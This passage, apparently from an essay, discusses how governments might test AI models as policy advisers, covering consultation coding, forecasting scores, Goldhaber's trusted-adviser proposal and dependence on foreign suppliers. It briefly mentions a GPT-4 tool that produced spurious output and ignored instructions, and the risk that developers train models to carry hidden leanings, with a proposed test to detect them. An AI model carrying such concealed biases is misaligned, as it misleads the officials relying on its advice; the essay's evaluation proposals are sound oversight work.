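| A program sent each document to a GPT model | 473 codes and 57 overlapping themes, later reduced to nine | Yes, for every code |

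All four methods found the same broad subjects, including human rights and security. The experts also noticed implicit assumptions and relationships in the documents. The custom GPT-4 best balanced depth and coverage, but it sometimes produced spurious output or failed to follow instructions, so people had to check its work throughout.

The program analysed each document separately, so its themes overlapped. Turobov and Coyle had to set the rules for merging 57 themes into nine, and those rules determined which themes remained, even though the program had seemed to need the least human judgment. In a carbon tax consultation, an official might merge "rural drivers have no buses" into "cost of living". The minister would then learn that people worry about money, but not that some of them would still have to drive to work after receiving a cash payment.

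Turobov and Coyle found no technical criterion for choosing a method, because the choice trades speed and cost against depth and control. They recommend that an accountable official approve the method, and that analysts normally leave the first round of coding to the model but develop the themes themselves. They also want a written protocol for every analysis that uses a model.

A ministry cannot measure how much depth it should give up for speed, but once it knows what it needs, it can test for that. If it must find every legal objection to a carbon tax, it can plant some in a set of practice responses and count how many each method misses. Consult's developers did something similar with artificial responses whose themes they already knew.

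The study also can't show whether a model reads more deeply than experts, because it used the experts' reading as the standard. It tested models from 2024, and newer ones may catch more implicit meaning. Even with a better model, people would still have to decide who writes the rules for merging themes and who answers for the result.

### Testing an adviser's analysis

Finding themes is only a small part of policy work. PublicTechnology's *Government reveals AI vs human tests for policy reports* (2025) describes a test closer to giving advice, in which people reviewed a body of evidence with and without AI tools. The AI was instructed to draw three or four main implications for British policymakers from the evidence. The review took 90.5 hours with AI and 117.75 hours without it, a saving of 23%. More than half of the saving came from the analysis phase, which took 34 hours without AI and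 less than half as long with it.

The test compared the reviews on speed and quality, but even a good review can lead to a bad policy. A clear and accurate summary of the evidence on carbon taxes, for example, might not help a minister decide whether voters would accept one. The tools also date from early 2024.

Public bodies often lack the material for a better test. Jeni Tennison, who chairs a panel that advises the British government on responsible AI, writes in *Update from the GDS Responsible AI Advisory Panel* (2026) that language models are hard to evaluate, especially when an organisation has no collection of questions that people have answered well. A finance ministry could start such a collection from its old tax memos, noting which ones proved sound and why.

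Forecasting can provide some of the missing answers, because events eventually show who was right. A common measure is the Brier score:

Score = (*p* − *o*)²

Here *p* is the probability the forecaster gave, and *o* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. An adviser that gives an 80% chance that fuel sales will fall by next summer scores 0.04 if they fall and 0.64 if they don't. The ministry could ask its economists the same 200 questions on the same day and compare the average scores. Nobody knows the answers yet, so the model can't have memorised them, as it could have if the questions were about past events.

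Nobody can score a forecast about a tax rate that the country rejects. Questions that resolve within a year may also be easier than those about 2047. A very good forecaster could still be a poor adviser if it asked the wrong questions.

In a simulation, an AI adviser can try several tax rates from the same starting point. It could also respond to other countries' reactions in a simulated energy crisis or trade dispute, though the results would depend on the designers' assumptions about how those countries behave. Comparing the adviser's recommendations with those of expert analysts measures only how far they agree.

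A ministry could combine these tests, using forecasts for the parts of a decision that events will settle and experts' reasons for the rest. A poor result on any part would be a good reason not to rely on the adviser for that part, but a good result would be weaker evidence because none of the tests covers the whole decision.

### The case for trusted advisers

Some people want governments to rely on AI advisers for their most important decisions. Goldhaber, in *Wise AI Advisors at the Hinge of History*, argues that such advisers could help humanity avoid an uncontrolled intelligence explosion, meaning a rapid rise in AI capability once AI systems can build better ones. For this to work, people must trust their advisers, the advisers must reason reliably enough to deserve that trust, and different advisers must share enough common ground to trust each other's reasoning. If an intelligence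 explosion were dangerous, the advisers would then warn everyone, and governments could coordinate their response. Goldhaber insists that developers must not train the advisers to reach that conclusion, since doing so would destroy the trust.

Shared reasoning matters because a government might act only if it expects others to act too. Suppose two neighbouring countries would each gain 4 points if both taxed carbon. A country that taxes alone gains nothing because its factories leave, and a country that doesn't tax gains 2 points whatever its neighbour does. Each should tax if it expects the other to, so trusted advisers could help by showing each government that the other has the same reasons to act.

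Better advice helps less if a country does best by leaving the effort to others. If a country gets 5 points instead of 2 for not taxing while its neighbour taxes, each country gains by not taxing, whatever the other does. An honest adviser that served only its own government would have to say so. Goldhaber suggests that advisers could also recommend institutions and technology for verifying agreements, and the countries in this case would need something like them.

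Laura Gilbert, who led the Incubator for AI in its first year, makes a more modest argument for AI advice in *How AI can transform policymaking* (Gilbert, 2026). She argues that policies fail because nobody asks the awkward questions. Her main example is a £3.7 billion reform of British probation, launched in 2014 without a pilot. The government paid companies based on whether offenders committed new crimes, but the data took two years to arrive and couldn't show which company deserved the credit. Ending the contracts early cost another £467 million.

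An AI critic could have raised that problem in minutes, and an official could have checked it without special knowledge. Fidelity and capability hardly conflict in this use of AI. But by Gilbert's own account, probation staff did object, and the government went ahead anyway. An AI critic helps only if someone has to answer its objections, for example in writing before a minister can approve the policy.

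### Foreign suppliers, hidden leanings and officials' judgment

Dunn argues that Britain is giving political influence to software it doesn't control, because the underlying models come from the United States and China. A supplier could raise its prices, or the supplier's government could restrict access. A ministry that built its tax analysis around one model might then be unable to reproduce its own figures.

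Bowie reports that Jack Perschke, founder of the company Great Wave AI, proposes a shared system that would let departments swap one model for another. A senior official quoted under a false name prefers France's approach, which includes a domestic developer, Mistral, and a government system called Albert. Turobov and Coyle also favour models that governments run themselves, partly because sending documents to a commercial model may break an institution's data rules, though they accept that this takes more resources. If these models are also weaker, governments give up some capability to gain control, which may be worthwhile for sorting consultation responses but not for complicated forecasts.

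Swapping models won't help if they all share the same bias. In a later essay, *Good AI Epistemics as an Offramp from the Intelligence Explosion*, Goldhaber warns that developers have an incentive to train away a model's concerns about AI development. Carbon taxes could create a similar conflict of interest, because AI companies use a lot of electricity and a tax could raise their costs. A ministry could check for this with another hint test, by telling the models in half of the trials that the tax exempts data centres.

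Goldhaber suggests testing models for good habits of reasoning and giving them a shared body of knowledge that people can inspect. He also hopes governing a system of many advisers will prove easier than perfecting a single model. A reader of his essay asked whether anyone could make AI reason well in fields with little data without also making it much more capable in general. If no one can, the work could speed up the developments he wants advisers to warn about. Goldhaber's plan also depends on finding a way to check whether advice is wise, and he lists the difficulty of doing so as a reason for doubt.

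Officials may also lose the ability to do the work themselves. Experiments in which people defer to an AI's wrong answers show how relying on AI could affect a single decision, but the long-term loss of skill is harder to measure. A junior economist who never reads consultation responses may not learn which complaints come up every time and which are new. Dunn's interviewees described a quiet handover of control over advice. In the FDA's survey of 2,067 civil servants, 79% were at least slightly concerned about AI at work, but only 3% gave an example of something that had gone wrong (*Back civil servants to 'rewire Whitehall', report urges*). The low number of examples is mildly reassuring, although people might not notice a gradual loss of skill.

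Governments can choose which work to hand over to AI so that staff keep the skills to check it. When the technology department used Consult's software on 800 responses about digital inclusion, staff still had to read all of them to write the report. This reduced the time saved but kept staff familiar with what people had written. A finance ministry could have economists design one carbon tax a year without AI and compare it with the AI adviser's version. If the economists' designs got steadily worse, the ministry would know it was losing the people it needs to check the adviser.
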